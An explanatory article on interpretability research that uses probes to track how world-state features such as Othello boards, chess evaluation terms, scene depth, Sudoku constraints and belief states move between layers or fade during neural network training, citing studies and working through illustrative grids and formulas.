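# Why world-state features move between layers and fade during neural network training

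## World-state features and how they are followed through training

A world-state feature is a variable that describes the situation behind a neural network's input and that an observer can read from the network's activations. Examples are the occupant of a square on a game board, the hidden state of a random process, and the depth of a scene in a photograph. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output. It does this in a series of steps called layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them according to adjustable settings called weights, and passes on a new list. Training changes the weights in many small steps so that the output comes closer to a target, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game. Researchers can often work out the situation that produced the words or moves from the activations alone, even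 when the target doesn't include it.

As training goes on, a world-state feature may peak and then weaken, or it may become easiest to read in a different layer.

### The Othello board as an example

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input for each game was a list of squares in the order of play, with no board, colours or rules, and the network was trained only to predict the next move. Its top prediction broke the rules 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

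The network is an eight-layer transformer, the design behind today's language models. It keeps a vector of 512 numbers for each move in the sequence. In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier moves, and then a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, and later layers read from the sum. This running vector is called the residual stream, and "the activations after layer 3" means its state once layer 3 has added its results.

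Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network's activations encoded the state of the board. A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a feature from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, did poorly at predicting whether a square was black, white or empty. Their error never fell below 20%, compared with 27 to 29% for the same probes on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reached an error as low as 1.7%, using the activations after layer 7.

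Part of the problem was how the feature was defined. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network encodes each square relative to the player about to move, as mine, yours or empty. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) compared the two definitions using linear probes at every layer. Accuracy on black and white stayed near 75%, compared with about 53% for a probe that always answers "empty". Accuracy on mine and yours rose from 90.8% after layer 1 to 99.5% after layers 6, 7 and 8. Either description can be converted into the other by someone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot do the conversion because it only computes a weighted sum.

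A feature is decodable by a particular kind of probe if such a probe can predict it on held-out data, meaning inputs not used to fit the probe. Decodability doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the network's representation of the board in the last two layers did not change the predicted moves, even though the probes were most accurate there.

### Probe formulas and scores

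Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Because the probes never influence the network, a researcher can put one at every layer and repeat the measurement as training proceeds. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for DeepMind's self-taught chess network, which differs from the Othello network in receiving the current position as its input. Write z for the activations at one layer after a given number of training steps. The probe's prediction is then

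g(z) = w · z + b, for a feature with continuous values,

g(z) = σ(w · z + b), for a yes/no feature.

The vector w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the result can be used as a probability. The researcher fits w and b to the known values of the feature on one set of inputs and scores the probe on another.

For continuous features the usual score is the coefficient of determination,

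r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where the sums run over the test inputs, c is the feature's true value and c̄ its average. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always answers with the average scores 0. For yes/no features McGrath and colleagues balanced the data so that half the answers were yes, and reported accuracy above chance, s = 2a − 1, where a is the share of correct answers. Guessing gives a = 0.5 and s = 0, and 90% correct gives s = 0.8. Both scores run from "nothing beyond a guess" to "perfect", which lets one chart hold both kinds of feature.

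The meaning of both scores depends on the data set. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes reading each r² between a floor, the best score attainable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best score attainable from all of it. Garg trained transformers to pool the results of several imaginary scientific studies and then changed the mix of studies. The probe's r² for one intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data had become less informative. The probe recovered 82% of the gap between floor and ceiling after the change, compared with 78% before it, so the lower r² was not a sign of a damaged representation. Using the same inputs throughout training avoids this problem, because the floor and ceiling then stay fixed and any change in the score must come from the network or from noise in the fitting. McGrath and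 colleagues did this with a fixed collection of human games.

### The layer-by-time grid

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at a given training step. Fitting a probe for a feature at every layer of every checkpoint produces a layer-by-time grid, with layers on one axis and checkpoints on the other. The table below contains four invented grids for a three-layer network with three checkpoints. Each entry is the probe's r².

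| Pattern | Layer | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| | 2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| | 3 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Migration | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| | 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Fading at one layer | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| | 2 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| | 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Fading at all layers | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
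| | 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| | 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Migration is a change during training in the layer from which a feature is best decoded. Under steady growth, every row rises from left to right and layer 3 is always the best layer. In the invented case, the best layer is layer 2 at the first two checkpoints and layer 3 at the last. No score falls in that grid, and layer 3 still overtakes layer 2, so migration does not imply that the feature left its old layer.

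A feature fades at a given layer when it becomes less decodable there as training continues. In the third grid, layer 3 drops from 0.70 to 0.40 while the other layers improve, so a researcher who probed only layer 3 would wrongly conclude that the network was losing the feature. In the fourth grid, every layer peaks at step 10,000 and then declines. Real grids can mix these patterns. For instance, a feature can fade in one layer and grow in the next, which also produces migration.

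"Late" can mean late in training or late in the network. A late-layer drop is a fall in decodability from the middle layers to the final ones within a single checkpoint, which is a column of the grid. Fading is a fall along a row, within one layer across checkpoints. The migration grid has a late-layer drop at step 10,000 (0.70 in layer 2, 0.50 in layer 3) but no fading, while the grid that fades everywhere has no late-layer drop at any checkpoint. The Othello network has a late-layer drop, with the error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes rising from 1.7% after layer 7 to 4.6% after layer 8. These errors were measured on one finished network, so they don't show whether the error after layer 8 was lower earlier in training.

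The grid also depends on the kind of probe used. A refit probe is trained afresh at every checkpoint, so its score measures how well any probe of that kind can do there. A frozen probe is trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to others, so its score shows whether the old way of reading the feature still works. If the feature sits in the first number of the activation vector at step 10,000 and in the second at step 100,000, a refit probe scores the same at both steps, but the score of a probe frozen at step 10,000 collapses by step 100,000. The invented grids above assume refit probes, as in McGrath and colleagues' study.

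### What a later layer can add

A rise in the score from one layer to the next looks like a gain in information, and for a whole layer it cannot be one. The reason is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. If a network computes activations z₁ from an input x, and then computes z₂ from z₁ and nothing else, then for any feature c of the input

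I(c; x) ≥ I(c; z₁) ≥ I(c; z₂).

Each layer can keep or lose information from the previous layer. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board exactly, so the input already contains all the information about the board.

Later layers can make information easier to read. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier with no world state to track over time, to predict the object in the picture. The probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The layers could not have added information about the object, but they had rearranged it into a form that a weighted sum could pick up.

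Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They fix a family of predictors and define usable information as how much seeing the data improves that family's predictions. With unlimited predictors, this reduces to mutual information. With linear predictors and a fixed spread of errors, it reduces to r² multiplied by the feature's variance. Computation can create usable information. In their example, deciphering a coded message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it helps any reader who cannot break the code. A probe score in the grid measures usable information.

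The same reasoning explains curves that peak in the middle of a network. In *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) probed a 24-layer speech model for the identity of spoken words, and the linear probe's estimate of the information was highest in the middle layers. The probe recovered more when they let it retrain all the remaining layers as well, so the earlier layers already contained the word information in a nonlinear form. The decline after the peak is harder to interpret, because the inequality allows a real loss, but a weak probe can also miss information that is still there. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) had the same problem with their decoders in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, where they reconstructed the input of individual layers in image networks. In layers with a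 real bottleneck, larger decoders kept recovering more, so the researchers treat their r² as a lower bound.

In sequence models, the inequality covers the vectors of all positions taken together, whereas a probe normally reads the vector at one position. Before the first layer, that vector contains only the current token and its place in the sequence, as *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) notes. Attention then brings in information from other positions, so the information about a feature at a single position can actually increase with depth. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured a case of this in a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Information about a word's identity, at that word's own position, declined through most of the network and rose again in the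 top two layers. They point out that the information in a whole layer could not recover this way, and they attribute the recovery to the surrounding words.

The vector for the twentieth Othello move likewise starts with no information about the previous nineteen. Hazineh and colleagues found attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) that draw only on one player's earlier moves, which is a plausible way to gather information about the board. The rise in accuracy from 90.8% to 99.5% probably comes both from gathering information into that vector and from converting it into a simpler form, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone how much each contributes.

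*Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) writes out the ordering of layers for plain feed-forward networks and notes that it holds during training, so it applies within each column of the grid at every step. No comparable rule applies across training steps. The network at step 100,000 computes its activations from the input, not from the activations of the network at step 10,000. The information about a feature at layer 3 may therefore rise, fall, or rise and then fall over successive checkpoints, limited only by what the input contains.

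### Three explanations for a fall

When a feature's probe score falls during training, there are three main possible causes. The feature may be compressed, meaning that the network represents it with less activity or in fewer dimensions, or discards it, which leaves less for a probe to detect. It may be redundant because the network now reaches the same answer by another route, so the output no longer depends on the feature and there is no longer training pressure to maintain it. Or it may be re-encoded, with the information still in the network but in a nonlinear form, at another position or in another layer, where the probe does not detect it.

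These explanations can overlap, since a feature that has become redundant is an obvious one to compress. They can also produce the same probe score, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. For example, a refit linear probe's score at layer 3 could drop from 0.70 to 0.40 because noise had swamped the feature, because the network had dropped it as useless, or because the network had combined it with another variable, as with the black and white discs.

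## Where world-state features have been seen to weaken, and where they have not

The clearest case of world-state features weakening comes from McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero's chess network. AlphaZero is quite different from a sequence model that tracks a hidden situation, because it receives the current position as input and only has to evaluate it. The other evidence comes from a vision-language model before and after robot training, fully trained Othello and Sudoku transformers, and small transformers that learned to predict a random process.

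### Threats, material and imbalance in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, which the researchers treat as its layers. Each block computes an update from neighbouring squares, adds it to the activations it received and sets any negative result to zero. Its output is 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. After the last block, one output branch gives a probability for every move and another estimates the result of the game. The network trained for a million steps on games against itself, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

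To train their probes, McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 human games from the ChessBase archive and removed repeated positions. For each continuous feature, they sampled 100,000 positions to fit the probe and another 30,000 to test it. They wrote 116 of their features themselves and took 93 more from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates a position by scoring different aspects of it separately. Three of the Stockfish scores matter here. Threats measures attacks on pieces, such as an attack on an undefended piece or a safe pawn advance that would attack a more valuable piece. Material adds up the values of the pieces, which change with the phase of the game. Imbalance compares the two sides' counts of each type of piece and, for example, gives credit for having two bishops against a bishop and a knight.

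With 16,384 weights to set, a linear probe could easily fit accidents of its training positions. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the size of the weights and minimised

(1/N) Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

along with a similar small penalty on b. The second sum pushes most weights to zero, so the fitted probe is sparse, meaning that it reads only a small share of the activations. They chose λ separately for each probe using validation data. As controls, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input and to a target made of random numbers.

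Many features started to become more decodable around step 32,000, roughly when the network's choice of opening moves changed quickly. Stockfish's total score for the position is a typical example, with an r² that was very low early on, began to climb substantially after step 16,000, exceeded 0.75 at step 64,000 when measured after ten blocks, and levelled off around step 128,000.

For threats, material and imbalance, r² in the well-trained network peaks in an early block and then drops sharply in later ones. This drop counts as fading only if the later blocks once scored higher. For imbalance, McGrath and colleagues report a decline in the later blocks at all points in training, so the drop did not develop late in training. For material, they describe the later blocks' r² as falling after about 100,000 steps, which is their only clear description of fading over time. (They attach this date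 to a plot that they elsewhere assign to imbalance, but the date fits material better, given what they report about imbalance.) They give no date for threats. A second training run from a different random start produced similar grids, so these patterns are unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

The network was still improving as the material feature faded. From sharp, tactical openings, the step-128,000 version won 53.7% of its games against the step-64,000 version and lost 12.5%. From quieter openings, it won 37.8% and lost 3.8%. The training schedule cut the learning rate tenfold at step 100,000, so the timing of the fall could be due as much to that cut as to what the network was learning about chess.

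The result also depends on which measure of material the probe was fitted to. McGrath and colleagues also tried a simpler count, with one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The difference between the two sides on this count became predictable only with training, and more so in deeper blocks. Stockfish's material score, which includes terms that depend on the position, became harder to predict. The network may have learned its own way of valuing pieces, in which case the fall in r² would partly reflect its disagreement with Stockfish. Threats and imbalance are also scores that Stockfish assigns to a position, so they are less like simple facts about the board, such as which piece occupies a square, than the name "world-state feature" suggests.

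### Used and discarded, or re-encoded

McGrath and colleagues suggest two explanations for the late-layer drop. The network may use the information in further computation and then discard it, or it may encode the information in a more complex, nonlinear way that a linear probe cannot detect. In either case, they think the three features are probably intermediate results that the network does not use directly to choose a move or evaluate the position.

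Another of their experiments supports this for imbalance and complicates it for the other two. They tried to predict the network's own evaluation of a position from a handful of Stockfish scores c, using

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They fitted w and b again at each checkpoint. Material began to carry weight at 16,000 steps, and threats at 32,000 and beyond. Imbalance received a small negative weight and contributed almost nothing. An output that hardly varies with imbalance is consistent with a network that has no further use for it in its last blocks. Material and threats do help to predict the output, so something correlated with them must reach the end of the network, even though the sparse probe cannot read Stockfish's version of them there.

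A drop in the later blocks is a little surprising in this architecture, because each block adds to the activations it receives, and whatever the update leaves alone carries on to the next block. McGrath and colleagues measured how individual activations varied with the pieces on the board over 1.4 million grandmaster positions. One activation aligned with the e4 square responded to opposing central pawns in all 20 blocks. Another responded first to an enemy bishop in the centre, later to an enemy pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 that attacks e4. So the network carries some information forward unchanged and gradually replaces other information. Such replacement could cause the drop in threats or material, although the researchers did not trace those features through individual activations.

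A sparse probe's score can also fall when a feature's information is still present but spread over more activations. McGrath and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a channel that is active on the opponent's queen's square whenever the queen can be captured, and zero everywhere else. The channel holds all the information, but a queen is more often capturable on some squares than on others. A probe penalized for every weight may cover only the common squares, so its r² stays below 1. A code spread over many activations therefore scores worse than a compact one that carries the same information. The penalty can also lower the score of a feature that has only been compressed to a smaller scale.

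They suspect that this affects threats. Probes for specific threats did well, including whether the opponent can capture the queen and whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Accuracy on the checkmate threat rose throughout the network. The network evidently computes threats, so the overall measure may score low because the network encodes threats in a spread-out way or weighs them differently from Stockfish. Refitting a denser or nonlinear probe to the same blocks and checkpoints could help separate these explanations.

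### Depth perception after robot training

Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, measured a much larger network before and after a change of task. Molmo2-ER is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. MolmoAct2-LIBERO started from Molmo2-ER's weights and was trained further to control a robot. Both have a 36-layer transformer, so each layer in one corresponds to the same layer in the other.

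The further training had three stages. The transformer first learned to predict robot movements written as tokens, on a mixture of robot and general image data. The developers then added a separate module that generates actions and trained it while keeping the transformer's weights fixed. Finally, they trained everything together on LIBERO, a collection of robot tasks. Because this is fine-tuning on a new objective with new data, it can show that training removes or hides a feature, but not that continuing the original training would do the same. The comparison also covers only the start and end of fine-tuning, so it cannot show which stage caused the decline or whether it was gradual.

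The feature was scene depth, the distance from the camera to each part of the image. At every layer of both models, Hackett and colleagues trained a separate probe to reproduce the depth map that another network, Depth-Anything-3, produced for the same image. Each probe has 41.8 million parameters, which makes it much more flexible than the sparse linear probes used on AlphaZero. The score, d₁, is the share of pixels for which the probe's depth and the reference depth differ by a factor of less than 1.25 after the whole map is rescaled. The images were 400 frames from LIBERO. A quarter of the data was held out by whole recordings, so that near-identical frames could not appear in both the training and test sets. The robot model had been trained on LIBERO, so its lower scores are probably not due to unfamiliar images.

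| Layer | Base model | After robot training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.712 | 0.636 | 0.076 |
| 8 | 0.663 | 0.566 | 0.096 |
| 11 | 0.699 | 0.523 | 0.176 |
| 20 | 0.684 | 0.644 | 0.040 |
| 28 | 0.712 | 0.629 | 0.083 |
| 32 | 0.754 | 0.576 | 0.178 |
| 35 | 0.752 | 0.506 | 0.246 |

The robot model scores lower at all 36 layers, so depth faded throughout the network. From layer 28 to layer 35, the base model's score rises by 0.040, while the robot model's falls at every step, by 0.123 in total, and ends at its lowest point. The best-scoring layer also moved, from the last few layers of the base model to layer 5 of the robot model. That move is weak evidence of migration, and the steady late decline is more convincing. The robot model scores 0.652 at layer 5 and 0.644 at layer 20, each score comes from a single probe, and scores at neighbouring layers can differ by more than that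 gap. The robot model's score also dips to 0.523 at layer 11.

Hackett and colleagues then tested what causes the final decline. Attention and the feed-forward network add separate outputs to the residual stream, so the researchers could delete one and still run the rest of the model. They deleted the feed-forward or attention outputs of three consecutive layers at a time and trained a new probe at layer 35 for each deletion. Deleting the feed-forward outputs of the last three layers raised the robot model's score from 0.506 to 0.584. Deleting the attention outputs of those layers raised it only to 0.537, and deleting the feed-forward outputs in the base model raised that model's score by only 0.015.

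The authors describe this as recovering most of the final drop. The robot model's per-layer score was 0.576 after layer 32, just before the three layers in question, and the deletion returned it to about that level. It did not restore the earlier loss relative to the base model. For these last three layers, at least, much of the depth information was still in the stream, but the feed-forward outputs made it harder for the probe to extract. The likely reason is their size. In the first two-thirds of the network, the stream is 100 to 1,000 times larger than any single feed-forward output, but near the end it is only about ten times larger, so a late output can change the stream much more.

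The researchers ran each ablation probe with a single random seed and did not test whether the deletions affect the robot's performance. Depth is also a property of the current image, so the model does not have to track it over a sequence.

### Boards that stay readable

The Othello network is closer to the case of interest because it has to work out the board from a list of moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) fitted a linear probe after each of its eight layers to predict whether each square was empty, mine or yours. On 1,000 held-out games, accuracy was 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% after the last three layers (5, 6 and 7, counting from zero). Hazineh and colleagues found 99.5% in the same three layers. Cao and colleagues also fitted the layer-5 probe separately and got 99.37%, so differences of this size mean little.

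Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes did get worse after the last layer of an Othello network, as the previous section described, but they predicted whether pieces were black or white. A probe that predicts mine or yours doesn't depend on whose turn it is. If the final layer makes the turn harder to read, the black-or-white probes would get worse while the mine-or-yours probes would not, though neither study tested this. In both Othello and chess, whether probe accuracy drops can depend on how the researcher defines the feature.

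Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found that some world-state features weakened and others did not in the same network. In Sudoku, the player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit once. They trained an eight-layer transformer on the written steps of a solver for 2.7 million puzzles. Tokens place digits in cells, starting with the puzzle's clues, and special tokens mark where the solver makes or retracts a guess. The network solved 97.5% of held-out puzzles. The probes read its activations at the token that marks the end of the clues.

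Probes for whether a given digit already appears in a given row, column or box reached perfect accuracy in the middle layers and did not get worse in the last one. The network also keeps this information in the same form from layer 4 to layer 7. A probe fitted at any of these layers worked almost perfectly at the other three without refitting, while probes fitted at layers 1 to 3 did not transfer to later layers. The network relies on the directions these probes found. When Kniazev and Fijalkow edited them at layer 4 to mark a digit as already present, the network's top prediction changed on 99.7% of 300 boards.

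They also fitted probes for candidates, the digits that could still go in a cell. These probes were perfect from layer 4 to layer 6 but deteriorated sharply at layer 8. The information is still present at layer 8, because a digit is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, and probes can still decode all three there. Decoding them first and then applying this rule would recover the candidates, but a single weighted sum no longer does.

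The last feed-forward network is a plausible cause. It contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has only one candidate left, and each then raises the output scores of all nine digits for that cell by about 3 points. The correct digit usually leads already, so the boost leads the network to fill that cell. These outputs might disturb the candidate probe, as the late feed-forward outputs disturbed depth in the robot model. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not test this by deleting the neurons and refitting the probe.

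In their network, frozen probes made a representation look as if it had faded when it had not. They fitted the row, column and box probes at the end of the clues and applied them unchanged to later steps of the solution. The share of boards that the probes read perfectly fell towards zero as the grid filled up, but the area under the ROC curve stayed at 1.0 for layers 4 to 7. This area is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher value than a randomly chosen "no" case, so it doesn't depend on the probe's threshold. On a nearly full board, almost every digit is present in every row, column and box, so a threshold set for sparse boards is in the wrong place. The same error could appear when a researcher applies a probe from an early checkpoint to a later one.

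These Othello and Sudoku results all describe networks after training. They show that the board can still be decoded from a transformer's last layers, but not whether it was easier to decode there earlier in training. Kniazev and Fijalkow leave the question of when their network acquires its representation to future work.

### Belief states in very long training runs

Researchers have also followed a simpler world state during training, that of a hidden Markov process. In this process, an unobserved state changes at random from one step to the next and produces a visible symbol each time. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called the belief state. With three hidden states, the three probabilities add up to one, so the belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle.

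Shai and colleagues showed that transformers trained on such sequences encode the belief state linearly, but less strongly at some checkpoints in the middle of training. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) extended that work with many more measurements and much longer runs. The network was a four-layer transformer with about 142,000 parameters, trained on sequences of ten symbols. A linear probe predicted the belief state from the final layer's activations, and its mean squared error was measured on 1,024 fixed held-out sequences. A lower error means the belief state can be decoded more accurately.

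In 16 runs of 10 million steps, the error kept falling roughly as a power law, with each tenfold increase in steps cutting it by about the same factor. The network's predictions improved in a similar way. Farrugia-Roberts then trained one network for 100 million steps, 100 times longer than Shai and colleagues had. The error fell for about the first 30 million steps, then rose, and then appeared to level off.

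Farrugia-Roberts explains the turn with a small model. A transformer of limited size cannot compute the exact belief state, so training may lead it towards a slightly different representation. Let γ(n) be the activations after n steps, α the representation that they approach, and β the one that encodes the exact belief state, with β = α + δ. Suppose that the network approaches α as a power law,

‖γ(n) − α‖² = A n⁻ᴱ,

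with A and E positive. The error measured against the exact belief state is then

‖β − γ(n)‖² = A n⁻ᴱ − 2(γ(n) − α) · δ + ‖δ‖².

Early in training the first term dominates and the error falls as a power law. Late in training only ‖δ‖² is left and the error levels off. In between, the middle term can push the error below that final level if the network passes close to β on its way to α. For example, suppose that in one dimension α is 0, β is 1, and the network starts at 10. Its squared error against β is 81 at the start, 0 as it passes 1, and 1 at the end. The error rises once the network has passed β, even though the network is still getting closer to α.

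Farrugia-Roberts derived this model after seeing the error start to rise at about 50 million steps, and it correctly predicted that the error would later level off. A simple version, with a fixed angle between δ and the network's path, did not match the size of the observed changes when fitted to the data. If the model is roughly right, the feature seems to fade mainly because the network settles on its own approximation of the belief state, while the probe's error is measured against the exact one. The network has not necessarily lost the feature. AlphaZero's valuation of material may have moved away from Stockfish's in a similar way.

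Of these cases, this is the closest to late fading in a sequence model, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one run of a very small network. Farrugia-Roberts probed only the final layer, so the belief state may have become easier to read in an earlier layer while it weakened in the last. Without a prediction-loss curve for the long run, it is unclear whether the network's predictions kept improving after the turn.

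The checkpoints needed for a layer-by-time grid of board features already exist. For *MetaOthello*, a project on transformers trained on variants of Othello, Chawla, Hall and Lovato released seven eight-layer networks, each saved after epochs 1, 5, 50, 150 and 250, along with linear probes for mine, opponent's and empty squares at every layer. They provide one set of probes per network and game variant, not one per checkpoint, so a grid for the standard-Othello network would take 40 probes, one for each of eight layers at five epochs. If an epoch is one pass through the network's 20 million training games, the first checkpoint probably comes too late to show the board first appearing, but the later ones are well timed to show whether it fades. None of the Othello or Sudoku studies discussed above followed the board across checkpoints, so they don't show whether a transformer's record of the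 board weakens late in training.

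## How the best layer for a feature moves during training

The most detailed measurement of features migrating between layers comes from a language model. It covers grammar and the logical relation between sentences, which are properties of the text rather than of a situation the text describes, so these features differ from those in a network that tracks a game board.

### Linguistic features in XLM-R

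XLM-R is a transformer trained to fill in missing words in text from 100 languages. For *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained its 12-layer, 270-million-parameter version for 1.5 million updates. They saved 39 checkpoints, one every 5,000 updates up to 50,000 and one every 50,000 after that. At each checkpoint they fitted new linear probes for several linguistic tasks and averaged the scores of five fits.

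They ran two of these tasks on the lower layers as well as the final one. In dependency arc classification, the probe receives two grammatically linked words and classifies the link, such as subject or object. In XNLI, it receives two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The probe's input includes the vectors of both items and their elementwise product, which lets it pick up interactions that a weighted sum of the two vectors would miss.

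The final layer learned quickly. It reached 98% of its best score within 20,000 updates in every language on the simpler task of detecting whether two words are linked at all, and after about 100,000 in most languages on XNLI. Its scores then fell in many languages and on several tasks, even though the network's predictions of missing text kept improving in every language. Blevins and colleagues suggest that the languages compete for the network's limited capacity. However, the languages that lost most were not consistently the same from task to task, so the competition doesn't simply hurt a fixed group of languages.

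Meanwhile, the lower layers kept improving, and many overtook the final layer. The best internal layer beat the final one by an average of 7.59 percentage points on arc classification and 2.93 points on XNLI. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated an "expected layer", an average of the layer numbers weighted toward layers with better scores. It fell in all eight reported combinations of task and language, by between 1.08 layers (Hindi) and 2.79 (Japanese) on arc classification and between 0.43 (Hindi) and 2.49 (Bulgarian) on XNLI.

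The same thing happened when they trained a probe in one language and tested it in another, with average falls of 1.10 layers on arc classification and 1.02 on XNLI. It also happened in a test with no trained probe, which matched English words to their translations by comparing the network's vectors directly. The expected layer in that test fell by 1.66 on average, so the shift is unlikely to come from how the probes were fitted. All of this evidence comes from a single training run, and the researchers note that a larger model or different data could behave differently.

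### What the expected layer can hide

Blevins and colleagues define the expected layer in words, as the "average layer weighted by relative performance", and give no formula. The natural way to write it is

E = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ) / Σ s(ℓ),

where ℓ is the layer number, s(ℓ) is the score at that layer, and both sums run over all layers.

The scores in their version are probably not plain accuracies. XNLI has three possible answers, so guessing gives 33%, and the final layer never exceeded 62.9% in any language. Suppose the top six layers scored 67% and the bottom six 33%, and training then swapped the two halves' scores. With accuracies as weights, E would fall by 2.0, from 7.5 to 5.5, which is less than the fall of 2.49 for Bulgarian. The weights must therefore exaggerate the differences between layers, for instance by counting only the part of each score above some baseline.

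The choice of weights changes the size of the result, but the index has a bigger problem. The table below uses invented accuracies for a four-layer network. The first row shows an early checkpoint, and the other two show alternative versions of a later one.

| Checkpoint | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | E, plain accuracy | E, accuracy above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
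| Late, lower layers improve | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.45 | 2.38 |
| Late, only the last layer changes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.46 | 2.33 |

In the second row, the lower layers represent the feature better than before. In the third row, no layer has improved and the last one has got worse. The expected layer falls by about 0.2 in both cases when it is calculated from plain accuracies, and by about 0.6 or 0.7 when it is calculated from the amount by which each accuracy exceeds 0.5. The single best layer also moves towards the input in both cases. Only the whole grid of accuracies distinguishes them, so a study of migration needs to publish it. Blevins and colleagues publish heatmaps for several languages and report that lower layers kept improving late in training, so XLM-R looks more like the second row than the third.

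The same measurement problem arises when a language model has to keep track of facts in its input. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models prompts that assign a task to each of several named entities, then add distracting text and ask about one of the entities. This test is closer to tracking a situation than tests of grammar are, although the facts appear in the prompt and never change. In Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints, the gap in probe accuracy between the best layer and the final layer grew from each of seven checkpoints to the next, reaching 0.317.

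While the gap grew, the answer could still be decoded from the final layer with an accuracy of about 0.38, compared with 0.17 for guessing among the six tasks in the prompt. A widening gap could mean that the final layer got worse, or that it improved more slowly than the best one. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap doesn't show that information disappears at the final layer.

The best layer also depends on which part of the layer the probe reads. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probes on fully trained vision and language models. They probed the residual stream after each layer and the intermediate results within the layer, such as the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network. In the vision models, the best place to probe was most often the activations inside a feed-forward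 network, and the best depth was most often the final layer. In the language models, probing the normalised input to the feed-forward network at 60% of the model's depth recovered 86% of the improvement available from searching every location.

How a probe combines the vectors of several words also matters. *Where meaning lives* (2026) tested 58 features of word meaning in ten language models, and changing how a word's vector was extracted moved the results about as much as changing the model. The paper also plots a score-weighted centre next to the single best layer, which shows where the two disagree. A training study has to use the same location and extraction method at every checkpoint, or the best layer may appear to move when only the measurement has changed.

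### Feature migration in a vision transformer

Probes can only follow features that a researcher has already labelled. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for features in the activations themselves. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, processes them much as a language model processes words, and adds one extra vector that collects information about the whole image. The researchers trained a 12-layer vision transformer for 300 epochs to classify ImageNet photographs, and another on a smaller dataset with broader categories. The features in an image classifier are whatever helps it to name the object, and it doesn't track anything over a sequence.

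They trained a sparse autoencoder on the extra vector at each layer and epoch they sampled. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Here the vector has 192 numbers, the dictionary has 960 entries, and each image uses about 32 of them. Each entry counts as one feature, and its profile is the list of its activations on the test images.

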